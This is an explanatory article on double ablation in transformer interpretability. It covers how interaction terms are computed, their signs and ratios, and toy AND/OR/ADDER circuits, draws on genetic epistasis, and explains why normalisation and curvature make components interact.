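# Double ablation in model interpretability: what joint effects reveal about two causal pathways, and how noisy the interaction estimate is

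## Ablation and the four measurements of a two-site experiment

Double ablation is an experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers ablate a part by replacing its activity with something uninformative and running the rest of the network as usual. If a behaviour then gets worse, the part contributed to it. Researchers often find two parts that contribute to the same behaviour and then have to work out how they are related. The parts may lie on separate routes from input to output, they may be successive stretches of a single route, or one may be a backup that carries the behaviour when the usual route through the other fails. Ablating each part alone does not distinguish these possibilities. Double ablation adds a run with both parts disabled and compares the joint damage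 with the sum of the separate damages.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Two kinds of component do this computation. An attention head moves information between positions, such as a name from near the start of a sentence to its last position. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers still use as a standard test model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Researchers number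 both layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. In this literature, a component is any part of the model that researchers can disable, from a whole MLP down to a single neuron inside it or a direction in the stream. A site is where the researcher intervenes.

After the last layer, the model turns the stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. To measure a particular behaviour, researchers usually take the logit difference, the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to the alternatives. Components add their outputs to the stream, and the logit difference is nearly linear in the stream, so each contribution appears as an amount added to or subtracted from the difference.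 The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

### Ablation, noising and denoising

An ablation replaces a component's activity with something else, most simply zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activity as a constant. It instead used the component's mean activity over a reference set of prompts. The researcher can also copy in the component's activity from a run on another prompt, a technique called activation patching.

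Patching works in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If the first is the clean prompt, with "Rome" as the right answer, and the second is the corrupted one, noising puts activity from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run to find sites where the change breaks the answer. These are the sites the behaviour needs. Denoising puts Colosseum activity into the Louvre run to find sites that are enough to restore the answer. The two directions can rank sites very differently. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 medium both ways on a single task and found a rank correlation of 0.15. Double ablation belongs with noising because it starts from a working run and disables two sites.

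That single task was indirect object identification (IOI), which recurs throughout this literature. The model reads an unfinished text that mentions one person twice and another once, like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right next word is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, some of which are backups that take over when others fail. Over 100,000 examples, the intact model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. For their ablations, they used average activity from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

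### Four outputs and one interaction

With two sites, A and B, there are four conditions to run. The outputs below are invented, on a scale typical of logit differences.

| Condition | Output | Example | Drop from intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Y0 | 3.6 | – |
| A ablated | YA | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| B ablated | YB | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Both ablated | YAB | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The single effects are Y0 − YA and Y0 − YB, and the joint effect is Y0 − YAB. The interaction, I, is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

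I = (Y0 − YAB) − (Y0 − YA) − (Y0 − YB) = YA + YB − YAB − Y0

In the example, the single effects add up to 1.2 and the joint effect is 2.0, so I = 0.8. Calculating I directly from the four outputs gives the same value: 3.1 + 2.9 − 1.6 − 3.6 = 0.8. A pair is additive when I is zero, subadditive when I is negative and superadditive when it is positive. These terms describe only the value of I and leave open how the two sites are connected. A measured I carries the sampling error of all four outputs.

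The same number has another reading, which is often the more useful one. In the intact network, ablating B costs Y0 − YB. In a network that has already lost A, ablating B costs YA − YAB. The change in B's effect is therefore

(YA − YAB) − (Y0 − YB) = YA + YB − YAB − Y0 = I

In the example, ablating B has an effect of 0.7 when A is intact and 1.5 when A is ablated. The effect of ablating A grows by the same 0.8, from 0.5 to 1.3, when B is ablated. Because of this symmetry, we cannot tell from the interaction I alone which site comes earlier in the computation or which depends on the other. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) base a search method on this change in effect. They remove a known set of components and rank all the others by how much their effects grow.

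Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 1,000 prompts about an event that "lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where a sensible completion is a later year. They scored the model by the mean logit of later year endings minus the mean logit of the rest. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. So ablating MLP 2 lowered the score by 0.733 when MLP 1 was already ablated, compared with 0.517 in the intact model.

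The second reading can also be used to check published tables. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, and lists the joint damage and the summed single damages for all 15 pairs among six heads. Ablating heads 0.1 and 0.2 together lowers the logit difference by 0.732, while their single damages sum to 2.244. The other sums in the table imply single damages of about 1.512 for head 0.1 and 0.732 for head 0.2. So ablating head 0.1 does no further damage once head 0.2 is gone, although head 0.1 does the most damage of the six when ablated alone. In all four pairs of heads from the same layer, and in none of the other eleven, the joint damage equals one head's single damage to within rounding. The paper interprets these four pairs as redundant, but real redundancy is seldom so exact, and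 code that masked only one head per layer in the joint runs would produce the same figures.

### What a ranking by single effects assumes

Moving terms around in the definition gives

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + I

A common way to find the parts responsible for a behaviour is to ablate every component once, sort the components by effect and keep the top of the list. This is popular partly because it takes few ablations. GPT-2 small needs 144 ablation conditions to score every head alone and 10,296 to cover every pair. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one component from an intact network. But a researcher who treats the top of the list as a set is predicting what the components do together from what each does alone. That prediction leaves out the interaction term, I, and MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue that anyone who does not measure interactions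 is assuming they are zero.

Their example is a classifier that decides whether a sentence is in French. Replacing one word with an English one doesn't change the classification, so each word's measured effect is close to zero, but replacing all the words does change it. They also mention exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Here single effects mislead in the opposite direction. If one input starts on and the other off, flipping either input takes the output from 1 to 0, while flipping both leaves it at 1. Each single effect is 1, the joint effect is 0, and I is −2.

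Trained networks contain pairs like the French words. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examined DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA sequences, and ablated two rows of weights in one of its MLPs. The ablations raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 0.0218 and 0.0064 separately, and by 2.04 together. A ranking by single effects would have put both rows near the bottom. Only partly suppressing the rows shrank the interaction to 0.0528, so its size depends heavily on how thorough the ablation is. On the IOI task, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 heads and identified three (4.11, 9.9 and 10.0) that contribute little individually but substantially in pairs.

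*Perturbation Probing* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It ranks individual MLP neurons and tests whether pair interactions spoil the ranking, using 184 pairs of leading neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, on 16 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers summed the interactions and compared the total with the shortfall that single-neuron effects left unexplained. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, and the paper concludes that the additive ranking is a fair first approximation. That may be right for the total, but positive and negative interactions cancel in a sum, as MacLeod and colleagues warn about checks of this kind, so a weak correlation leaves open whether particular pairs interact strongly. Sixteen prompts are also few for estimating a correlation.

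### Signs and ratios in published papers

Papers on double ablation use different names and signs for the interaction. The jet study calls I "super-additivity", the DNA study calls it "epistasis" (a term from genetics), and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it "cross-interaction". Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report a different quantity, INT, which is the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, reverses the sign for its pairs, so a negative value means that removing both blocks harms performance more than the sum of their separate effects.

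The sign also depends on the output measure. A damaging ablation lowers a logit difference but raises a loss. For a loss, the effects are therefore increases, and the formula for raw outputs becomes I = YAB + Y0 − YA − YB. For the two DNABERT-2 rows, this gives an interaction of 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118, which is correctly positive.

Other papers report ratios. The MambaVision study reports that removing all six attention blocks of its smallest model lowers performance by 6.96 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) gives a median "redundancy ratio" of 0.74 for pairs of features in a biological model and describes it as subadditive, which implies that a ratio of 1 means additivity. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) divides the interaction, rather than the joint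 effect, by the sum of the single effects, so a ratio of 0 means additivity. Its clearest case is AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, where the single effects of a set of heads and a set of MLP neurons add up to 7.628 and the interaction is −1.806. The paper reports a ratio of −0.237, which would be 0.763 if the joint effect were divided by the sum instead.

| Published quantity | Value for an additive pair | Conversion to I |
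|---|---|---|
| Joint − sum | 0 | Use as printed |
| Sum − joint | 0 | Reverse the sign |
| r = joint ÷ sum | 1 | I = (r − 1) × sum |
| q = (joint − sum) ÷ sum | 0 | I = q × sum |

Both ratio conversions need the sum, so a ratio reported without it cannot be converted back into logits. Gong and colleagues report that ablating the main IOI heads together with their backups does 1.9 times the summed damage of the separate ablations. That figure gives the interaction's direction and relative size, but the effect may still be small if the sum is small. Ratios also become unstable when the sum is near zero, as *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* warns about its own figures. The two DNABERT-2 rows have a joint-over-sum ratio of about 72, mostly because the denominator is 0.0282. If one ablation helps the model and the other hurts it, the sum can be negative, and then a ratio above 1 no longer means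 that the pair is superadditive.

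## What subadditive and superadditive results say about the wiring

The sign of an interaction is a clue to how two sites are connected. It is easiest to interpret in small circuits whose wiring we already know.

### AND, OR and ADDER circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C reaches the output. C needs both signals to work in the AND version, but either is enough in the OR version. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the ADDER, in which C passes on the sum of the two signals. Suppose each circuit outputs 1 when intact and 0 when A and B are both ablated, and that A and B each supply half of the ADDER's output.

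| Circuit | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Single effects | Joint effect | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, ablating either site causes the full loss, so the joint effect is less than the sum of the individual effects. A chain, in which A feeds B and B feeds the output, gives the same numbers because the signal must pass through both links. Both arrangements are shared paths. In the OR circuit, ablating one site alone has no effect, and the full loss appears only when both are ablated. In the ADDER, ablating a site removes its half of the output whether or not the other site is intact.

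Heimersheim and Nanda's illustration contains both kinds of shared path. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives the two words together. The head and the neuron form a chain, and the copied "Nobel" and the "Peace" already at that position form an AND. Ablating both members of either pair would give a subadditive result, so we cannot tell from the sign alone whether two sites work in sequence or side by side.

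Chen and colleagues also built the three circuits as one-layer transformers with two attention heads. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1, and the model adds the two outputs to get x. The AND circuit computes ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 with both heads and 0 with one or neither. The OR circuit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is 1 with one or both heads and 0 with neither. In the ADDER, one head outputs 1 and the other 1.5. The output is 2.5 with both heads, 1.5 or 1 with one, and 0 with neither, so I is again zero.

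The AND and OR circuits have identical heads and differ only in the step after the addition. The sign of I can therefore depend entirely on how later parts of the network process the combined signal.

### Restoration reverses the sign

Instead of damaging an intact network, researchers can start from the network with both sites ablated and restore them. Restoring A leaves only B ablated, so the output rises from YAB to YB. Restoring B raises it to YA, and restoring both raises it to Y0. The joint gain minus the sum of the single gains is

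(Y0 − YAB) − (YB − YAB) − (YA − YAB) = Y0 + YAB − YA − YB = −I

In the earlier example (outputs of 3.6, 3.1, 2.9 and 1.6), restoring A raises the output by 1.3, restoring B raises it by 1.5, and restoring both raises it by 2.0, which is 0.8 less than the sum of the separate gains. When we measured damage instead, the joint effect was 0.8 more than the sum. A subadditive result therefore suggests a shared path in a noising experiment but a backup in a denoising experiment, so we need to know which way the researchers patched to interpret it.

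This proof assumes that both experiments use the same four network states. Ordinary denoising starts from a run on a corrupted prompt, where every component, not just A and B, carries corrupted activity. That run matches the double ablation only if A and B together carry everything relevant that differs between the prompts. Otherwise, denoising measures a different interaction, whose sign need not be opposite to that of I.

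The algebra also explains how Chen and colleagues tell the gates apart. I can be rearranged as the gain from restoring A to the doubly ablated network (YB − YAB) minus the loss from ablating A in the intact one (Y0 − YA). If a connection matters under noising but not under denoising, I is negative, and they label it AND. They label it OR if it matters only under denoising, and ADDER if it matters under both.

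They applied these labels to GPT-2 small on the IOI task, then cut one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component. For AND connections, cutting two changed the model's output probabilities about as much as cutting one. Cutting one OR connection changed the probabilities very little. For ADDER connections, cutting two had a much larger effect than cutting one. These results agree with the toy circuits, but the test is not fully independent because the labels already reflect the effect of corrupting connections.

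Better evidence comes from comparing the labels with what Wang and colleagues had found each head to do. AND connections into a component mostly came from heads with different jobs. Induction heads, for example, attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They took input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that copy information from the previous token. OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one head that steers attention away from the repeated name. We would expect this pattern if the labels are right, because a computation needs all of its different inputs but may still work without one of several similar ones.

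### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Published papers use "redundancy" for interactions of both signs. MacLeod and colleagues apply it to a superadditive case, in which a language classifier can do without any single word of a French sentence. Gong and colleagues likewise call the main IOI heads and their backups a redundant module. Ablating all eleven heads together lowers the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, while the individual effects add up to only 0.67.

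*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* and *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* use the same word for the opposite result, a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects. Their explanation is that the two ablations destroy some of the same thing, so adding the single effects counts the overlap twice.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, mixes the two meanings of "redundant". It divides the joint effect of ablating several heads by the sum of their single effects and labels ratios below 1 redundant, but it also calls a group of these heads "mutually substitutable backup heads". If each head could stand in for the others, ablating one would do little and ablating all of them would do a lot, so the ratio would be above 1. The six leading heads have ratios of 0.17 to 0.24. For six heads with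 equal single effects, a ratio of one sixth, or 0.17, means that ablating all six does no more damage than ablating one. That looks like a shared path or an output measure that has stopped responding to further damage.

Counting changed answers can make heads look redundant even when their effects simply add up, if changing an answer takes a larger drop in its margin than ablating any one head causes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that answer questions about pictures, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers ablated a group of 21 heads that promote the learned answer. On 85.5% of the examples where this changed the model's answer, no single ablation was enough to change it. The study uses this percentage as its measure of redundancy. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%. Single ablations still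 lowered the margin for the learned answer by 0.2 to 1.7.

"Redundant" is clearest in its engineering sense, where a redundant part is a spare. Two components are redundant if either can do the job without the other, which makes the damage from ablating both superadditive. When two ablations destroy some of the same thing, "overlap" is a better word. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which studies how models exploit repetition in random text, uses the word this way. In four models, the researchers separately ablated the five strongest induction heads, the rest of a larger group of heads, and the whole group. The effects of the two parts added up to well over the effect of the whole, and the study concludes that the parts overlap heavily.

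### Reading the size of the joint effect

When ablating either of two sites alone does damage, the size of the joint effect is more informative than the sign of I. The table below varies the joint effect and keeps the single effects from the earlier example, 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B.

| Joint effect | Example | I | Effect of ablating A once B is gone | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the larger single effect | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 | One loss offsets the other: opposed parts |
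| Equal to the larger single effect | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | Complete shared path |
| Between the larger single effect and the sum | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial overlap |
| Equal to the sum | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | Separate contributions |
| Above the sum | 2.0 | +0.8 | 1.3 | Backup |

Two components can have different single effects even when they share a complete path. If everything A does passes through B, and B also serves other routes, ablating B does more damage than ablating A. Ablating A as well as B then adds no further damage.

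Overlap can reduce the joint effect only to 0.7, the effect of ablating B alone. At that point, B's damage includes all of A's, so ablating A adds nothing once B is gone. If the joint effect is below 0.7, ablating A must improve a network that has already lost B. This can happen if A and B push some quantity in opposite directions and a later component works only when they balance, since removing either one upsets the balance and removing both restores it.

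The jet-tagging heads discussed earlier belong in this row. Ablating head 0.1 alone does about 1.512 of damage, ablating head 0.2 alone does about 0.732, and ablating both does 0.732. Taken at face value, ablating head 0.2 after head 0.1 would undo 0.780 of the damage. Neither kind of redundancy can explain this, because overlapping heads would have a joint effect of at least 1.512, and heads that substitute for each other would have one above 2.244, the sum of the single effects. Heads 1.0 and 1.3 show the same pattern, with a joint effect of 0.738 and a sum of 2.236. The two heads in each pair might really oppose each other, but these results also strengthen the suspicion that the joint runs masked only one head per layer.

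### Double mutants in genetics

Geneticists used this reasoning well before interpretability researchers did. They delete two genes separately and then together, and compare the double mutant with the result expected from the single mutants. *Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St Onge and colleagues, 2008) describes the two main ways the double mutant can differ from that expectation. If it does worse, the interaction is synergistic, which can reveal pathways that compensate for each other. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, where an organism survives the loss of either gene but not both, as in an OR circuit with survival as its output. If the double mutant does better than expected, the interaction is alleviating, often because the two gene products work together or in sequence, so one deletion has already disabled the pathway.

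The expected fitness of a double mutant depends on the rule used to combine the single effects. If Wx and Wy are the fitness of the single mutants, such as their growth rate, with the normal strain at 1, the additive rule predicts Wx + Wy − 1, the product rule predicts Wx × Wy, and the minimum rule predicts the lower of Wx and Wy. For single mutants at 0.8 and 0.7, these rules give 0.50, 0.56 and 0.70. A double mutant at 0.55 would be alleviating under the additive rule, close to neutral under the product rule and synergistic under the minimum rule. A fourth rule, based on logarithms, differs from the product rule by at most 0.02 for harmful mutations.

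Mani and colleagues checked 63 weak synergistic interactions from one yeast study against growth measurements from another. They confirmed 53 using the minimum rule but only 21 using the product rule. For finding related genes, they favour the product or logarithmic rule, partly because most gene pairs should not interact and these rules usually come closest to that result.

Under the additive rule, observed minus expected fitness is Wxy − Wx − Wy + 1, which equals −I, so a negative interaction in genetics means superadditive damage. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* points out that the product rule becomes additive when fitness is on a logarithmic scale. The same relationship holds in language models, where a logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so adding effects on the logit difference means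 multiplying effects on that ratio.

Mani and colleagues rescored measurements from *Systematic pathway analysis using high-resolution fitness profiling of combinatorial gene deletions* (St Onge, Mani and colleagues, 2007). St Onge and colleagues took 26 yeast genes that help the cells resist a DNA-damaging chemical and deleted them singly and in pairs. In the presence of the chemical, 113 of 323 pairs departed significantly from the product rule, 68 of them synergistic and 45 alleviating. The researchers then divided the alleviating pairs by how sensitive the double mutant was to the chemical.

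| Sensitivity of the double mutant | Pairs | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above both single mutants | 4 | Partial overlap |
| Equal to the more sensitive single mutant | 14 | Complete shared path |
| Equal to both single mutants | 10 | Complete shared path, with equal single effects |
| Below the more sensitive single mutant | 17 | One loss offsets the other |

Nine of the ten pairs in which all three mutants were equally sensitive involve proteins that bind, or probably bind, each other. This fits an AND circuit, since a protein complex may fail when any of its parts is missing.

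The 17 pairs in the last row show that one loss often offsets another in real systems, as in DNA repair. One repair process creates intermediate DNA structures that are toxic unless the cell resolves them. The protein Sgs1 and the two-protein complex Mus81-Mms4 each seem able to resolve them. Cells without Sgs1 and Mms4 die, but cells that also lack Rad51, which acts early in the process, survive, probably because the toxic structures never form.

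Geneticists can sometimes infer the order of two genes as well. For pathways in which each step promotes the next, St Onge and colleagues follow a rule of Avery and Wasserman that X acts before Y if the double mutant resembles the mutant without X and not the one without Y. The rule reverses in other kinds of pathway. Suppose X switches Y off and Y switches the output off. Deleting X turns the output off, but deleting Y or both genes turns it on, so the double mutant resembles the mutant without Y, the later gene. *Predicting genetic interactions from Boolean models of biological networks* (Calzone, Barillot and Zinovyev, 2015) likewise notes that mutations later in a pathway can mask earlier ones. Interpretability researchers need such rules less, because the order of the layers already limits which component can influence which.

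Ranking the mutants without measuring the size of their effects loses much of this information. *Derivation of genetic interaction networks from quantitative phenotype data* classifies pairs of mutations by inequalities between the four phenotypes. Its "additive" class includes pairs where each mutation does harm alone and the double mutant is worse than either single mutant, which can happen with partial overlap, exact additivity or backup. A separate class, "conditional", covers a mutation that has an effect only when the other gene is also missing, as with a backup that is idle in the normal organism.

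### Why four outputs do not fix the wiring

A double ablation produces four outputs, and very different circuits can produce the same four, partly because an output measure may have a floor. If ablating A already brings accuracy down to chance, ablating B cannot lower it much further, so two separate pathways look like a shared one. In Pythia-2.8B, one of the models in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating the whole group of heads destroys 97.1% of the gain from repetition. Any two parts of the group whose separate effects add up to more than 97.1% will look subadditive. Yeast growth has a floor at zero, and Mani and colleagues found that all 35 pairs with severe enough single effects came out as alleviating under the additive rule.

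A ceiling on the output can look like a backup in ablation results. The OR circuit that Chen and colleagues built is an ADDER whose output cannot exceed 1. Both heads are always active and together supply 2, so ablating one makes no visible difference. Neither head responds to the loss of the other, as a backup would.

A chain can also produce a superadditive result if it has spare capacity and the ablations are incomplete. Weakening either link alone may leave enough signal to reach the output, while weakening both does not. Similarly, in genetics, *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* interprets synergism as a sign of parallel pathways but adds that the two genes may also act in the same pathway.

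An interaction of zero is also hard to interpret. Suppose that two sites feed both an AND circuit and an OR circuit, and the network adds the results. The output is 2 with both sites intact, 1 with either one ablated and 0 with both ablated. An ADDER would give the same outputs, although the pair has an interaction of −1 in the AND circuit and +1 in the OR circuit. MacLeod and colleagues warn about this cancellation. Interactions can also cancel across prompts. If a pair behaves like an AND on half of the prompts and like an OR on the rest, the average interaction is zero even though I is nonzero on each prompt.

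What an interaction implies about the wiring also depends on where we measure it. Calzone and colleagues simulated double mutants in known on-off networks from cell biology, and they warn that the calculated interactions can change with the chosen output and the starting conditions. Earlier work on yeast metabolism had found pairs of mutations that were synergistic for one trait and alleviating for another. *Emergence and propagation of epistasis in metabolic networks* (Kryazhimskiy, 2021) derives mathematically how a weak interaction inside a metabolic network can become distorted on its way to a trait of the whole organism. Transformers have different equations but a similar problem, because many nonlinear steps come before the logit difference.

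### Experiments that separate the readings

Researchers can record the activity of any component in a neural network and set it to any value, which geneticists usually can't do with genes. If B comes later in the network than A, the simplest follow-up is to ablate A and record what happens to B. If B's activity collapses, B probably depends on A. If B contributes more, it is acting as a backup. If B does not change, any interaction must arise later in the network, where the effects of A and B meet.

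A change in B's activity may still have no effect on the output. To find out whether it does, researchers can ablate A again and this time freeze B at the activity it had in the intact run. Call the resulting output YA*. The interaction then splits exactly into two terms:

I = (YA − YA*) + (YA* + YB − YAB − Y0)

The first term, YA − YA*, is the part of the interaction that comes from B's response to the loss of A. The rest is the interaction that remains when B cannot respond. If YA* is 2.5 in the earlier example, B's response accounts for 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6 of the interaction, and the remaining 0.2 comes from elsewhere.

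This test distinguishes toy circuits that a double ablation cannot tell apart. In the table, the "idle backup" outputs nothing while A works and takes over fully when A is removed.

| Circuit | I | Output with A ablated and B frozen | Part from B's response | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain from A to B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND, side by side | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Idle backup | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
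| OR, both always active | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the chain, freezing B repairs all the damage, because B keeps sending the signal it received from A in the intact run. With an idle backup, freezing B makes the damage worse, because B stays inactive and can't compensate for the loss of A. In the other three circuits, B never responds to A, so freezing it changes nothing.

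The test has limits in a real model. Other components may also respond to the loss of A, and the remaining part includes their responses. Freezing B combines activities that may never occur together in normal use, and later components may behave abnormally as a result. If B comes before A, ablating A cannot change B's activity, so the researcher has to ablate B and freeze A instead.

Path patching is more precise than ordinary patching because it lets a change in A reach only one chosen target, whereas ordinary patching can affect every later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B also takes A's output as input and boosts or partly cancels its signal. Corrupting only the direct path from A to the output changes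 the result only in the second arrangement.

Path patching still requires a choice between noising and denoising. In a denoising test of the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring two paths in a corrupted run is sufficient to bring back "Prize", one from "Nobel" to the attention head and one from "Peace" to the neuron. The connection from the head to the neuron then recovers on its own because the head has the right input again. In a noising test, researchers have to leave that connection intact as well, so they find three necessary paths.

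## Why transformer components interact, and how the replacement activity changes the result

Two components, A and B, can interact even when neither responds to the loss of the other, because both add their outputs to the same residual stream and later steps work on the sum. If these later steps only added and scaled their inputs, A and B would never interact. But almost all of them are nonlinear: the normalisation before each component, the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, and the activation functions inside the MLPs. The logits are also computed after a final normalisation, so the logit difference is only nearly linear in the residual stream.

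### Interaction from normalisation alone

Normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, so that the next component receives input on a steady scale. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. A and B each write 2 in the first, which carries the answer, and other components write 3 in the second, which has nothing to do with the task. The intact stream is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the normalised signal is 4/5 = 0.80. Without A, or without B, the stream is (2, 3) and the signal is 2/√13 = 0.555. Without both, the signal is 0. So

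I = 0.555 + 0.555 − 0 − 0.80 = 0.31

Ablating B causes a drop of 0.245 in the intact network and 0.555 once A is removed. The drop is larger without A because removing A makes the stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller length makes B's contribution larger. We would expect the same pattern if B were a backup for A, but B writes exactly 2 in every run that includes it.

The sign of I depends on what else is in the stream, even if A and B are unchanged. If other components write −4 in the first coordinate, the intact stream is (0, 3). Removing either A or B gives (−2, 3), and removing both gives (−4, 3). The outputs for these three streams are 0, −0.555 and −0.80, so I is −0.31.

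The size of the interaction depends on how much of the stream A and B account for. In the original example, raising the second coordinate from 3 to 30 shrinks I to less than 0.001, under 1% of the joint effect. Khemais (2026) proves a general version of this in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*. For a given model, the curvature of the normalisation step is at most a constant divided by the square of the stream's length. Normalisation alone can therefore plausibly explain a large interaction only when A and B supply a large share of the stream.

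### Displacement times curvature

The same reasoning works for any later computation. Let z be the intact stream, and let δA and δB be the amounts that the two ablations remove from it. If A and B are heads in the same layer, and F is everything that follows, the four outputs are F(z), F(z − δA), F(z − δB) and F(z − δA − δB). The four stream values are the corners of a parallelogram. Ablating A in the intact network moves along one side, and ablating A after B moves along the opposite side. The two effects differ only if the slope of F differs between the sides. That depends on how far apart the sides are, which is δB, and on how strongly F curves between them:

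I = −δA · H · δB

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, averaged over the parallelogram. In the normalisation example, the average second derivative is −0.077, so −(2 × −0.077 × 2) ≈ 0.31, the same value as before.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this formula for a slightly different pair, a single component and everything that bypasses it, but the algebra is the same. They also show that the size of the interaction is at most the product of the two displacements' lengths and the largest curvature anywhere on the parallelogram. Small displacements therefore guarantee a small interaction, but the interaction can also be small when the displacements are large, because the curvature may be low or may average out.

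The interaction is exactly zero if either displacement is zero, or if the output is a sum of two separate functions, one of each displacement. Those functions can be nonlinear, so nonlinearity alone does not make two components interact. For that, a later step has to combine their signals.

As a check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activity of each of six heads in GPT-2 small from its clean value to its corrupted value on the IOI task. The interaction grew roughly linearly with the distance moved, which is what the formula predicts when only one displacement changes and the curvature stays about the same.

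### One component and the rest of the model

The interaction within the pair in that proof is easy to confuse with the interaction between two ablated components. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information past it. A researcher with a clean and a corrupted prompt can therefore set the component and its bypass each to clean or corrupted activity, and get four outputs from a single component.

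Under noising the bypass stays clean, and the drop in the output is the natural indirect effect, or NIE. Under denoising the bypass stays corrupted, and the gain is the pure indirect effect, or PIE. The difference between them is INT:

NIE = PIE + INT

INT is positive if the component matters more when the rest of the model has processed the clean prompt, as in an AND circuit, and negative if it matters less, as in an OR circuit. If we treat the component as A and its bypass as B, INT equals −I.

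The cross-interaction between two ablated components has the same sign as I. INT combines a component's interactions with everything else in the model, whereas a cross-interaction measures its interaction with one other component. Neither determines the other. In GPT-2 small, for instance, three of the backup heads have a clearly negative INT but almost no cross-interaction with the main heads whose function they share.

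Measuring INT takes two patched runs per head, or 288 conditions for all of GPT-2 small, far fewer than testing every pair. It can show which heads depend on the state of the rest of the model, but not which other heads they depend on.

### Where interactions are small

If INT were always zero, each head would get the same score from noising and denoising, so the two methods would rank the heads identically. The agreement between the rankings is therefore a rough measure of how much INT matters. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt differs only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on the task of completing a year. Larger models showed less agreement. The correlation on the year task fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, and the 0.15 on IOI mentioned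 earlier came from GPT-2 medium.

These tasks differ in many ways besides the similarity of their prompts. The IOI task allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers corrupted the same sentences in two ways. The correlation was 0.919 when they only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. The task and the model were the same, so the difference must come from the displacements. Swapping the names gives higher agreement, but noising then largely misses the heads that detect repetition, because the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name and those heads behave much as before.

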